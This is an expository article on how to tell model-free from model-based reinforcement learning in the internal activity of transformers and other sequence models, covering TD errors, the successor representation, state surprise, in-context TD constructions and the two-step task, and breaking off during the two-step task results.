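# Telling model-free from model-based learning in the internal representations of sequence models

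## What model-free and model-based learning mean in a sequence model

A sequence model is a neural network that takes in a series of items, such as words or moves in a game, and predicts what comes next. The most common kind is the transformer, the architecture of today's large language models. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that govern its computation, and they stay fixed afterward. But a model's predictions often still improve as its input grows. For example, a large language model can learn to predict the next room fairly accurately from a long enough record of someone wandering through a building, even if it started with no information about that building. Researchers call this improvement, which comes from the input alone, in-context learning. The improvement leaves open what the model has learned and by what rule.

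Reinforcement learning research distinguishes two standard ways to learn from rewards. In model-based learning, the system learns how states follow one another and where rewards lie, then uses that knowledge to compute values or choices. In model-free learning, it learns values or action preferences directly from experience, without estimating how states follow one another. The "model" in these two names is an internal description of the environment, while the "model" in "sequence model" is the network itself. A network could do either, both at once, or something that fits neither description.

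The difference between model-free and model-based learning matters most when the environment changes. A model-free learner stores a value for each state, which is a total of how much reward tends to follow it, with no record of why. If a road closes or a reward moves, the values of all the states leading to the change go out of date, and the learner has to travel from those states again to correct them. A model-based learner corrects one entry in its model of the environment and recomputes the rest. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, attribute the difference to long-term dependencies, because each stored value depends on everything that follows its state, so a local change in the environment forces changes to values throughout the store. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning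 to model-free mechanisms*, call the difference categorical. On their account, learning faster would not help a model-free learner on its first attempt after such a change, because it has not yet had the experience it needs. Before the change, both learners may well make identical choices, so good performance in familiar conditions is little help in predicting what a system will do in altered ones, unless we know which kind of learning produced it.

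### States, rewards and values

A state is the situation at one moment: a square in a maze, a position in a game or, for a language model, perhaps just the word that names the current location. A transition is a move from one state to the next. A reward is a number received along the way, though many sequences contain no rewards. The standard framework assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020) calls this the Markov assumption. An experimenter can write a prompt that satisfies it, but the network does not have to rely on it, because a transformer can use all of its earlier input at every step.

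A very small environment is enough for the remaining definitions. Every episode starts in state A, then moves to B with probability 0.7 or C with probability 0.3. Any reward comes at B or C, and then the episode ends. There are no actions to choose.

The discount, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards: a reward that lies k steps ahead counts for γᵏ times its face value. The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward to expect from that state onward. If R(s) is the expected reward in state s, and T(s, s′) is the probability that s′ comes next, values obey a recursive equation:

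V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s, s′) V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. If the discount is 1 and the reward is 10 at B and 0 at C, the value of state A is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The transition matrix, T, contains all the probabilities T(s, s′). In an environment with actions, each action has its own transition probabilities, and T is their average, weighted by how often the agent takes each action in each state. These frequencies are the agent's policy. T therefore describes the environment and the policy together, which matters whenever a network observes someone else's choices.

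### Learning a transition matrix

The simplest way to learn T is to count. If A has occurred ten times and B followed seven of those times, the estimate of T(A, B) is 7/10. A learner that also tracks rewards can put these estimates and the rewards into the equation above and solve for the values. It usually does so by value iteration, which repeatedly goes through the states and recomputes each value from its neighbours' values until they settle. According to Carvalho and colleagues, the computation for one pass scales with the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is why model-based methods scale poorly to large environments.

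A learner with an estimate of T can also measure how badly the estimate did on each new transition. State surprise is how improbable the observed next state was under the learned transition matrix, usually as a negative logarithm:

state surprise = −ln T(s, s′)

With natural logarithms, surprise is measured in nats. A transition with probability 1 has surprise 0, and surprise grows without limit as the probability falls toward 0. The estimate of T must come from before the transition, because updating on the transition first would raise its estimated probability. If all counts start at zero, any new transition has infinite surprise, so the learner needs positive starting counts, and early surprises depend on the values chosen.

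Neuroscience has a precedent for this signal. *States versus Rewards* (Gläscher, Daw and colleagues, 2010) contrasted model-free learning, which uses a reward prediction error, with model-based learning, which builds a model of state transitions. A state prediction error measures the discrepancy between the current model and the transitions that actually occur. Brain imaging of people doing a probabilistic decision task showed a neural signature of this error. The search for state surprise inside a transformer takes the same approach, using the network's activity instead of the brain's.

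State surprise is easy to confuse with the loss that language-model training minimizes. That loss is the negative log-probability of the next token (a word or piece of a word) under the network's own prediction. Researchers studying a network instead compute state surprise from a reference learner, a simple algorithm that runs on the same events as the network, and compare the learner's internal quantities with the network's activity. The network's predictions may agree closely with the reference learner's counts, but they don't have to.

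### Learning values from errors

Temporal-difference (TD) learning gets values without T. After each transition from s to s′ it computes the TD error, δ, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value predicted for the old state. It then moves the old value a little way in the direction of the error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. Suppose B is worth 10 and C is worth 0, and the learner already has both values right. V(A) starts at 0, and α is 0.1. A transition to B gives an error of 10 and raises V(A) to 1. Another transition to B gives an error of 9 and raises V(A) to 1.9. A transition to C then gives an error of −1.9 and lowers V(A) to 1.71. Over many episodes, V(A) rises to about 7 and fluctuates around it. A model-based learner would compute 7 from T, but the TD learner doesn't store the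 fact that B is more common than C. V(A) would also settle at 7 if A always led to a single state worth 7.

Q-learning, a widely used variant, stores a value for each state-action pair and computes its error using the value of the best available action in the new state. A learner can also store past transitions and repeat the same update on them later, which is called replay.

A TD error of zero means that what happened was no better or worse than predicted, though it may still have been unexpected. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, a review of research on eating behaviour, uses a morning coffee run to illustrate the difference. Getting a free donut with the order produces a positive reward prediction error, and finding the shop closed for maintenance produces a state prediction error. The closed shop is a slightly awkward example because it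 also means no coffee, which should produce a negative reward prediction error too. Real events often trigger both signals together, which accounts for much of the difficulty in telling them apart.

### The successor representation

The successor representation (SR), written M, is a table of expected discounted future visits to each state from each state. It is not clearly model-free or model-based. In the small environment, with a discount of 1, the row for A lists 1 visit to A itself, 0.7 expected visits to B and 0.3 to C. Multiplying each entry by the reward in that state and adding the results gives the value of A, which is again 7 when the reward is 10 in B and 0 in C.

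One can compute M from a transition matrix, by an exact formula, or learn it by TD updates that never store T. In the TD version the learner predicts visits in place of rewards. After a transition from s to s′ it updates the whole row for s:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α [1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)]

Here 1ₛ is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place for state s. The part in square brackets is the SR's TD error. It is a vector with one entry for each state, and no reward appears anywhere in it. (Conventions differ slightly. Russek and colleagues count the current state as a visit, as here, while Carvalho and colleagues start counting at the next state. If the two tables start out in agreement, their error vectors differ only by a factor of γ.)

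An SR learner's response to change shows why people place it between the model-free and model-based classes. Suppose all three learners have settled on a value of 7 for A. Each is then placed directly in C a few times and learns that C now carries a reward of 20. The model-based learner recomputes the value of A as 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13. The SR learner multiplies its stored row by the new rewards and also gets 13. The plain TD learner keeps its value of 7 until it goes through A again.

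A changed route has a different effect. Suppose we add a state S that always leads to A, and all the learners learn this. We then change the environment so that A always leads to C, but the learners experience this only from A onward. Once the model-based learner has corrected its row for A, it computes 20 for S as well. The SR learner also corrects its row for A, but its row for S still contains the old 0.7 and 0.3, so it still computes 13 for S. It needs new journeys that start from S to correct that row. Russek and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes. An SR learned by TD updates found the shortest path to a newly placed reward without further training, but failed to plan a detour when a barrier blocked the old path.

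Learning an SR by TD updates never involves estimating T, but it does capture which states follow which over the long run, so Russek and colleagues call it "arguably not really model-free". It also doesn't fit the definition of model-free learning above, which is to acquire values or action preferences directly, because an SR learner acquires neither until it is given rewards. Anyone who finds a TD error inside a network therefore has to check which prediction the error applies to. An error in predicted reward would be evidence of model-free learning, while an error in predicted visits would be evidence that the network has learned a good deal about the structure of the environment.

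### Learning in the weights and learning in the activations

These rules can operate in a network at two levels, which are easy to confuse. During training, a learning rule changes the weights. When the trained network then processes an input, its activations (the numbers it computes along the way) may also implement a learning rule, while the weights stay fixed.

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, is a clear example of TD learning in the weights. After each move, the learning algorithm used a prediction error to adjust the network's connections. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes how learning can also occur in the activations. Researchers trained recurrent networks, whose loops carry information forward in time, on a series of related choice tasks with different reward probabilities. Slow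 reinforcement learning shaped the weights until the activations carried out a separate, faster learning algorithm, which let the networks adapt to a new task of the same family without weight changes.

The fast algorithm need not resemble the slow one, so how a network was trained is a poor guide to what it does with its input. Training favours whatever computation does well on the training objective, and a network trained on TD errors might do best by estimating transitions within each episode. A network trained without TD errors can also come to compute something like them. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) reports internal features that resemble TD errors in Llama 3 70B, a language model trained only to predict the next token.

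The TD rule, as written above, stores one number for V(A) and adjusts it after every event. A transformer has no permanent slot for that number. At each new token it can attend to the earlier ones, so it might recompute V(A) from the whole history or reuse partial results stored at earlier positions. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) reports something similar in a transformer trained on planning tasks modelled on rodent behaviour. The network cached intermediate computations in memory tokens and used them at decision time. Its strategies fit neither standard model-free nor standard model-based planning, so a researcher who tests only for a table of transitions and a table of values could not classify this network.

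Researchers studying what the activations contain mostly start with the residual stream, the vector that a transformer carries from layer to layer for each token. Each layer adds its output to this vector, and later layers take the sum as input. In Llama 3 70B, the vector has 8,192 numbers.

Those numbers are hard to interpret one at a time because networks tend to spread a single concept over many of them. Testing each one separately also means thousands of statistical comparisons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that addresses both problems. It is trained to rewrite activity vectors as combinations of a few active features, with a penalty that keeps most of its units inactive at any moment. Each unit is called an SAE latent and ideally corresponds to something a person can name.

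A probe is a small predictor trained to read a chosen quantity, such as the identity of the next state, from a network's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. Researchers test whether the network uses it through ablation, which some papers call a lesion. They set a chosen part of the activity to zero and see what changes in the network's later activity or output.

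### When surprise and TD error can be told apart

Suppose an experimenter finds a latent that jumps at certain transitions and wants to know whether it tracks state surprise or TD error. How easily the two can be told apart depends on the task, as the small environment shows. The transition probabilities alone determine the surprise, which is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 nats for a transition to B and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 nats for a transition to C. The TD errors also depend on the rewards. Once both reference learners have settled, with a discount of 1, the signals are as follows.

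| Transition | State surprise | TD error if B and C are both worth 5 | TD error if B is worth 10 and C 0 | TD error if B is worth 0 and C 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B (probability 0.7) | 0.36 | 0 | +3 | −3 |
| A to C (probability 0.3) | 1.20 | 0 | −7 | +7 |

When B and C are both worth 5, A is also worth 5, so the rare transition to C is surprising but has a TD error of zero. A latent that still jumps at C cannot be tracking the TD error of value. If B and C are instead equally likely and worth 10 and 0, both transitions have a surprise of 0.69 nats, but their TD errors are +5 and −5.

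The case in the middle of the table, with B worth 10 and C worth 0, looks like a richer test because both signals vary. It is useless for this purpose. The value of A is 7, the errors are +3 and −7, and high surprise always comes with the negative error. The correlation between the two signals is exactly −1. Swapping the rewards turns it into +1. No other result is possible, since there are only two kinds of event and a straight line passes through any two points. Whatever correlation a latent has with surprise, it will have the same one with the TD error, apart from the sign. A million episodes would not help. (Early in learning, while the estimates are still moving, the two signals do come apart a little, but then the result hangs on the learning rate and the starting counts.)

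Adding a third outcome makes it possible to distinguish surprise from TD error. Let A lead to B half the time and to C and D a quarter of the time each, with rewards of 5, 10 and 0 respectively. The value of A is 5. The TD errors are 0 for B, +5 for C and −5 for D, and the surprises are 0.69, 1.39 and 1.39. Across episodes, surprise and TD error now have zero correlation, so a latent that tracks one cannot also track the other. This separation depends on the sign of the error. The absolute errors are 0, 5 and 5, which correlate perfectly with surprise, so a latent that responds to any large error, positive or negative, would be indistinguishable from one that responds to rare transitions.

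The SR's TD error is harder to separate from surprise because it doesn't depend on rewards, which the experimenter could otherwise adjust. In the original environment with two outcomes, its entries for B and C are +0.3 and −0.3 after a transition to B, and −0.7 and +0.7 after a transition to C. (Multiplying these entries by rewards of 10 and 0 and summing them gives the value errors of +3 and −7.) Each entry is perfectly correlated with surprise, positively or negatively. Adding the third outcome only partly separates the two signals. The entry for B is +0.5 when B comes next and −0.5 otherwise, so it is still perfectly negatively correlated with surprise, while the entry for C has a correlation with surprise of about 0.58. Whether an experiment can distinguish the two signals therefore depends on the transition probabilities and on which entry or summary of the vector the experimenter compares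 with the latent.

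## Where the two kinds of learning coincide in theory

A task with well-chosen rewards and probabilities can separate surprise from TD error. But even if a feature inside a network matches the TD error perfectly and has no correlation with surprise, the network could still be a model-based learner, because a system that has learned transitions can compute TD errors from them. Conversely, a system that learns only from TD errors can end up with the same information as a transition matrix. These overlaps limit what any internal signature can prove, and a few lines of algebra show how far they go.

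### The successor representation and the transition matrix

The successor representation M adds up expected visits over all future steps. T gives the probabilities one step ahead, T multiplied by itself gives them two steps ahead, and so on, so

M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + …

Here I is the identity matrix, which counts the present state as one visit. Multiplying the whole series by γT gives the same series without its first term. So M − γTM = I, and therefore

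M = (I − γT)⁻¹ and T = (I − M⁻¹)/γ

In the small environment with states A, B and C, T has 0.7 and 0.3 in A's row and zeros everywhere else, because the episode ends at B or C. The series therefore stops after two terms. With a discount of 1, M is I + T, so subtracting I from M gives T.

So once learning has settled, an SR learner and a transition learner have the same information in different forms. A researcher who decodes T from a network's activity can't conclude that the network learned T, since it may have learned M by TD updates, and a flexible enough decoder could do the conversion. (The two tables also have the same eigenvectors, which matters for studies of representational geometry.)

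Before learning has settled, the tables can differ considerably. With a discount of 1, a state that repeats with probability 0.90 and otherwise ends the episode has 10 expected visits. If the probability is 0.95, it has 20. An error of only 0.05 in a learner's estimate of T can therefore accompany an error of a factor of two in its M.

The formula also assumes a fixed policy. When the learner must find the best actions, computing the values from the model can be far harder. Feng and Zhong (2023) proved this in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* for decision problems that encode logic puzzles. A network with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width can represent the transitions and rewards of these problems, but no such network can represent the optimal values. In another family of problems, such a network can represent even the optimal policy,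 but still not the optimal values. A network may therefore represent the rules of its environment without representing the optimal values anywhere in its activity. These problems were constructed to be hard, though, and the tasks in interpretability experiments are usually small enough to solve with a few passes of value iteration.

### TD errors computed from a model

A model-based learner has values, so it can put them into the TD formula. Its values satisfy V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s, x) V(x), where x runs over the possible next states. Substituting this for V(s) in the TD error gives

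δ = [r − R(s)] + γ [V(s′) − Σ T(s, x) V(x)]

The first bracket is the reward received minus the reward expected. The second is the value of the state that followed minus the average value the model predicted. With B worth 10 and C worth 0, the formula gives errors of +3 and −7, the same as those of a settled TD learner. But this learner got its values by counting transitions, and would have the same values if it never computed the errors.

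The same substitution works for the TD error of the successor representation. For a settled learner, the error vector after a transition from s to s′ is

γ [1ₛ′ − T(s, ·)] M

The bracket is the error in predicting the next state: a vector with a 1 for the state that occurred and 0 elsewhere, minus the vector of predicted probabilities. Multiplying the SR's error vector by I − γT cancels M and leaves this bracket, scaled by γ. The SR's TD error and the transition learner's prediction error therefore contain the same information, and a linear transformation converts one into the other. This overlap does not depend on the correlations in any one task. Even if a task decorrelates single entries of the SR error from surprise, the full vector can still be converted into the transition error.

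### What repeated TD updates converge to

Suppose a learner has a fixed record of transitions and applies TD updates to all of it, over and over. (This is an extreme form of replay.) Let N(s) be the number of times the record leaves state s, T̂ the transition matrix obtained by counting, and r̂(s) the average reward on leaving s. In one pass, the errors for state s add up to

N(s) [r̂(s) + γ Σ T̂(s, x) V(x) − V(s)]

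The values stop changing only when the bracket is zero for every state. Setting the bracket to zero gives the model-based value equation with the counted transition matrix. The learner therefore ends up with the values that this matrix implies, even though it never stored a transition table.

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* has a well-known example with eight episodes and no discounting. One episode starts in A, moves to B with a reward of 0, and ends with another reward of 0. Six episodes start in B and end with a reward of 1. The last starts in B and ends with a reward of 0. Since six of the eight visits to B end with a reward of 1, every reasonable method gives B a value of 3/4.

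A occurs only once. In the counted model, A leads to B with probability 1 and no reward on the way, so A has the same value as B, 3/4. Repeated TD updates reach the same answer, because A's error is V(B) − V(A), which is zero only when the two values are equal. Monte Carlo learning, which averages the total rewards that followed each visit, gives A a value of 0, since the only episode through A earned nothing. Monte Carlo fits the recorded returns better, but its estimate for A doesn't use the evidence about B from the other seven episodes. TD learning uses that evidence without representing the fact that A leads to B.

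The agreement between TD and the counted model can begin well before convergence. Suppose each pass moves V(s) by the full average error for s. Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, show that if all values start at zero, the values after ℓ passes are

r̂ + γT̂r̂ + (γT̂)²r̂ + … + (γT̂)^(ℓ−1) r̂

This is the discounted reward that the counted model predicts for the next ℓ steps. A planner that looks ℓ steps ahead in the model computes the same value. In the eight-episode example, the first pass sets B to 3/4 and leaves A at 0, and the second sets A to 3/4. Someone who watched the values improve pass by pass could not tell which procedure was running.

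### Reading an error out of its parts

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activity vector, h. Suppose three probes can read the reward, the value of the new state and the value of the old state from the same vector, so that r = a·h, V(s′) = b·h and V(s) = c·h. Then

r + γV(s′) − V(s) = (a + γb − c)·h

The TD error is linearly readable too, even if the network never computes it, because the probe can do the subtraction. If the reward and both values were already readable, decoding the TD error adds no evidence for TD learning. All three might also be readable in a network that worked out its values from T.

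The argument applies only when all three quantities are in one vector. A transformer might have the old state's value only at an earlier token, and then the probe can't do the subtraction unless attention has copied that value forward. The argument is also weaker when the probes are noisy. If values are around 100 and the value probes are typically off by 2, a TD error of 1 is too small to detect reliably, so failing to decode the TD error doesn't show that the values are missing.

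State surprise is a partial exception. It is a logarithm of a probability, and a weighted sum can't compute a logarithm, so surprise may not be readable even when T(s, s′) is. But 1 − T(s, s′) is readable whenever T(s, s′) is, and it also grows as the transition becomes less likely.

### A transformer whose layers make TD updates

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that a transformer can do TD learning in its activations. They did this by writing down weights that implement it. Their transformer estimates values under a fixed policy and uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax (the step that turns attention scores into positive numbers that sum to 1).

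The input is a matrix with one column for each past transition. From top to bottom, each column contains the old state's features, the new state's features multiplied by γ, and the reward. One extra column contains the features of the state to be valued, with zeros below them. In the simplest version, a state's features are a 1 in that state's position and 0 everywhere else.

Each layer changes only the bottom row, which holds the rewards. For each column, it averages a contribution from every past transition and adds the result to the column's bottom entry. A transition's contribution is its own bottom entry times a score that compares its column with the receiving one. With the simplest features and a learning rate of α, the score includes −α if both transitions left the same state, and +αγ if the contributing transition left the state in which the receiving one arrived.

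The proof shows that, after any number of layers, the bottom-row entry for a past transition is exactly its TD error under the current value estimates, and the entry in the extra column is minus the current value of the state in question. All values start at zero, so the initial errors are the rewards. Each layer therefore makes one TD update over the whole record, and the number of layers is the number of passes. The value estimates exist only through their effect on the bottom row, not in a stored table.

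With the eight episodes as input and a learning rate of 1, this network would give A a value of 0 after one layer, 0.07 after two, 0.60 after fifteen and 0.72 after thirty, approaching 0.75. The value rises slowly because A's single transition contributes only a ninth of each layer's average.

Wang and colleagues also gave weights for several relatives of TD, such as TD(λ), which spreads each error back over earlier states. Because the values start at zero, the first update uses only rewards, and a one-layer network can only take a scaled average of the rewards received on leaving each state. Wang and colleagues correctly count this as one step of TD, but it doesn't use the next state, so a one-layer network provides no evidence about the feature that distinguishes TD from simple reward averaging.

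### What emerged in training

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. Wang and colleagues then trained transformers of the same kind from random weights, using TD to adjust the weights so that the outputs became good value estimates. The training did not specify how the network should compute those estimates. Each task was a random variant of Boyan's chain, a small standard test environment, with new transition probabilities, rewards and features.

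A three-layer network with the same weights in every layer was trained on 4,000 such tasks. Averaged over 30 runs, its weights were close to the hand-written ones, apart from a scaling factor. Two-layer and four-layer networks gave the same result, while one-layer networks learned the reward-averaging version. Wang and colleagues report the same overall conclusion from experiments with ordinary softmax attention and with CartPole, a pole-balancing task. The evidence is unusually strong because they could compare all the learned weights with a known algorithm.

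However, TD did not emerge when the transition probabilities or the features stayed the same across all tasks. Presumably a network gains little by learning transitions or values from its input when it can store the relevant facts in its weights. The accompanying theory is also weaker than the experiments. Wang and colleagues proved that, for a single layer, weights that enter a certain set stay there under the average training update. They did not prove that training reaches this set, which also includes weights that do not implement TD.

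Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) later filled part of this gap in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that as the number of layers grows without limit, the TD weights become a global minimiser of a training loss, meaning that no other weights score better, though others may score equally well. The same holds if training uses Monte Carlo returns instead of TD errors. They also trained 30-layer networks both ways, with 20,000 tasks per run, and both methods produced the same TD weights. Networks trained with Monte Carlo returns therefore still learned to apply TD to their input.

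One detail of these experiments bears directly on the distinction between model-free and model-based learning. During training, the input did not contain sampled transitions. It had one column for each state, with the true average features of the next state, which amounts to a row of the transition matrix. With such an input, each layer computes

V ← R + γTV

This is ordinary model-based evaluation of a fixed policy. At test time, the researchers gave the same networks sampled transitions, and the value estimates improved as the number of transitions grew. The same weights therefore perform model-based evaluation when the prompt contains T and TD learning when it contains experience, so inspecting the weights alone could not classify the network as model-based or model-free.

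Three papers from 2026 extend the constructions to more realistic networks and harder tasks. According to *Beyond Linear Attention*, a softmax layer can make a weighted version of the TD update, and repeated layers converge if each one shrinks the remaining error. *One for All* gives a non-linear transformer that estimates a state's value from its similarity to states in the prompt and makes successive TD steps with one fixed set of weights. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* constructs a two-layer transformer for choosing actions. It performs a softened form of Q-learning that averages over next actions, giving more weight to the better ones. As the weight concentrates on the best action, the update approaches standard Q-learning.

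*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) trained transformers on the updates of SARSA and actor-critic, two algorithms for improving a policy. The trained networks reproduced those updates on 100 new decision problems. This is less surprising than TD emerging from value prediction, because here the training targets came from the algorithms.

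### Why depth blurs the distinction

If each layer makes one TD pass over the prompt, and repeated passes converge to the values given by the transition matrix counted from the prompt, then adding layers brings a TD transformer closer to a model-based learner. In the idealised case where each update uses the full average error, the two agree exactly at every layer. A shallow network's values leave out rewards that lie too many steps ahead, as do the values of a model-based learner that looks only a few steps ahead.

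Transformers can get extra computation from generating tokens as well as from layers. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) analyses transformers that carry out successive TD steps this way. In the limit, they reach the batch-TD solution for the record in the prompt, and the only remaining error comes from the limited sample. In the tabular case, a learner that counts transitions has the same remaining error.

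Zhao and colleagues illustrate the overlap with a transformer that builds a transition matrix and uses it to reproduce, after every pass, the values of TD learning, which keeps no such matrix. In the first stage, each state has its own token. Attention matches every past transition with the state it left, and separate attention heads add up the next states, the rewards and the number of visits. Dividing the first two sums by the number of visits gives the estimated transition matrix T̂ and the estimated rewards r̂. The network then discards the individual transitions, and later layers compute the successive TD values from T̂ and r̂. Zhao and colleagues present the network as a TD learner, but by the definitions used here it is model-based, since it estimates how states follow one another and computes values from that estimate.

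The network can also keep less than the whole table. The successive TD values depend only on the vectors r̂, γT̂r̂, (γT̂)²r̂ and so on. In a regular environment, many of these are linear combinations of earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues proved that the smallest exact representation of this kind needs as many tokens as there are independent vectors in the list. In a task with 480 states and 12 independent vectors, their compressed form took 94.6% less memory than the full counted statistics. A network that used this form would have neither a complete transition matrix nor a table of final values. It would also be tied to one set of rewards, since a new reward may lie outside the directions it kept. So far this is only a possibility, because when Zhao and colleagues trained ordinary transformers to do the compression, the networks did not learn the structure, and their error stopped improving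 as the number of tokens grew.

The same work shows that the final values are weak evidence about the rule that produced them. TD with a small step size and TD with a large one reach the same values, provided both converge. Zhao and colleagues trained one network only on the final output. On new tasks, its values were within 0.04 of TD's after 30 steps but differed by as much as 0.63 at earlier steps. Training on the intermediate values as well removed most of the discrepancy in the learned weights. This is a reason to examine a trained network's intermediate layers, though even a perfect match there would be consistent with both the network that counts and the one that doesn't.

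### Attention without step-by-step errors

A transformer can also get the right values without computing any errors. To value A in the eight-episode example, it could attend to earlier occurrences of A and find that B followed. It could then attend to earlier occurrences of B and average the rewards, which gives 6/8. It never has an old prediction to correct. This is model-based learning, because the network estimates a row of T from the stored transitions. But it makes the estimate on demand, so there may be no transition table to find between queries.

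An online TD learner, by contrast, computes each event's error only once, from its values at that moment. The transformer of Wang, Blaser and colleagues lies between these two. It has an error for every transition, but it revises all of them in every layer, and the values used to compute an early event's error depend on later events too. If a researcher compares the network's activity with the errors of an online TD learner run on the same events, a poor match would not rule out this transformer's form of TD, and a good match would not establish online TD. Late in a long record, all the methods have similar values and therefore similar errors, so the activity could match any of them.

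Language models could not run this construction unchanged, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the token for an early event can't receive information from a later one. They might do something similar at each new token, using the history up to that point, but the theorem does not cover that case.

### Two definitions of the TD error

So far the TD error has meant the target minus the prediction. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, call this the explicit error. They contrast it with the implicit error, the change in the prediction for the same state after the update, divided by the learning rate. When values are stored in a table, the two are always equal because the update adds the learning rate times the explicit error to the state's entry.

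They can differ as soon as states share parameters. With linear features, where the value is a weighted sum of a feature vector x, the relation is

implicit error = explicit error × ‖x‖²

Here ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared features. If x is (1, 2), the implicit error is five times the explicit one. Updating on a batch of events adds another difference, because each event also changes the predictions for the others. With a non-linear network, there is no general formula. Rojas and Lee measured the gap in two tasks, balancing a pendulum and playing the Atari game Breakout. The gap was larger in the bigger, more non-linear networks, and it shrank as learning converged.

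Those networks learned by changing their weights, so the measurements don't carry over directly to learning in the activations, but the same ambiguity arises there. One researcher might define the TD error as target minus prediction and look for that quantity inside a transformer. Another might define it as the change in the network's value for a state after each event. In a non-linear network the two quantities could differ, so a match with one wouldn't imply a match with the other. This problem is usually hard to notice because the reference learner stores its values in a table, where both definitions give the same number.

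### What can still differ

The two kinds of learning overlap most after convergence, so early learning is more informative for telling them apart. The eight episodes show how much the order of events can matter. The table gives the value of A for three learners. All values start at 0, and the TD learning rate is 0.1.

| Learner | One pass, A's episode first | One pass, A's episode last | Repeated passes until settled |
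|---|---|---|---|
| TD | 0 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Counted transition matrix | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Monte Carlo average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A's episode comes first, B still has a value of 0, so TD passes nothing back to A. When it comes last, B has already risen to 0.42, and A gets a tenth of that. The counted model is the same in either order. But an order effect alone doesn't prove TD learning, because a model-based learner that gives recent transitions more weight has one too. The absence of an order effect doesn't rule TD out either, since enough replay removes the effect.

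Behavioural tests change the transitions to separate learners that store values from learners that recompute them. But a TD transformer of the kind Wang, Blaser and colleagues built starts each query with all values at zero and reprocesses the entire record. Once the changed transition is in the prompt, enough layers will carry its effect back to every earlier state, even without new journeys from those states. A standard test would then classify the transformer as model-based, although TD is a model-free method. The network should show stale values only if it stores value estimates at earlier tokens and keeps using them.

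The remaining difference is causal. In a network that counts first and evaluates afterward, changing the internal row for A should change the values of all states that lead to A. In a network that learned its values by TD, a researcher might decode the same row from the activity but find that changing it changes no values.

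## Behavioural tests and what they can tell apart

Behavioural tests use only a learner's choices as evidence. Psychologists developed them for animals and people, and researchers have since applied them to neural networks. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe outcome devaluation as the traditional gold standard. An animal learns to press one lever for one flavour of food pellet and another for a second flavour. The experimenter then makes one flavour unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness in another place, and returns the animal to the levers, which no longer deliver food. An animal that knows which lever leads to which flavour should avoid the lever for the unappealing one, while an animal that has stored only how much reward each lever gave should treat the two alike. Animals usually pass this test early in training but can fail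 it after enough practice.

The two-step task became so popular mainly because it provides a similar test on every trial, whereas devaluation provides only one informative test per animal.

### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed the task for people in a brain scanner (*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). Each trial starts with a choice between option 1 and option 2, which leads to one of two second-stage states marked by different colours, say pink and blue. Option 1 leads to pink 70% of the time (a common transition) and to blue the other 30% (a rare transition). Option 2 has these probabilities reversed. In the second-stage state, the participant chooses between two further options, each with its own chance of paying money.

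The transition probabilities never change, but the four chances of payment drift. After each trial the computer adds a random amount to each of them, with a standard deviation of 0.025, and keeps them between 0.25 and 0.75. Participants therefore have to keep learning which choices are most likely to pay.

Suppose a participant picks option 1, makes a rare transition to blue and wins money. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick option 1 again because that choice was rewarded. A model-based learner raises its value for blue and recalculates the value of both options. If the value of blue goes up by 0.1, option 1 gains 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and option 2 gains 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Option 2 gains more because it leads to blue more often, so this learner becomes more likely to switch to it. If the rare transition ends without money, the model-free learner becomes less likely to pick option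 1 again and the model-based learner becomes more likely to. After a common transition, both learners become more likely to repeat a choice that won money and less likely to repeat one that didn't.

The usual analysis is a logistic regression that predicts whether the participant repeats the previous first-stage choice. A pure model-free learner should be more likely to repeat a choice after a reward, whatever the transition. For a pure model-based learner, reward should interact with transition type, making repetition more likely after common transitions and less likely after rare ones.

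The model-free prediction assumes that the money acts directly on the first choice. In the simplest TD learner it doesn't. The first-stage option learns from the value of the second-stage option, and the money changes only that second value, so its effect reaches the first stage on a later trial. Researchers cover both cases with a parameter λ between 0 and 1:

Q₁ ← Q₁ + α[Q₂ + λ(r − Q₂) − Q₁]

Here Q₁ and Q₂ are the values of the options chosen at the first and second stages, and r is the payment. Only r updates Q₁ when λ = 1, because Q₂ cancels, and only Q₂ updates it when λ = 0. In simulations by Akam and colleagues that corrected for a confound described below, no value of λ gave a model-free learner the positive interaction that a model-based learner shows.

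### What people's choices and brain signals showed

Daw and colleagues tested 17 adults on 201 trials each. People repeated first-stage choices more often after a reward (p < 10⁻⁸), and the interaction between reward and transition was also reliable (p < 0.00005). The estimated reward effect was positive in 14 of the 17 people and the estimated interaction was positive in 10. Both were positive in 7.

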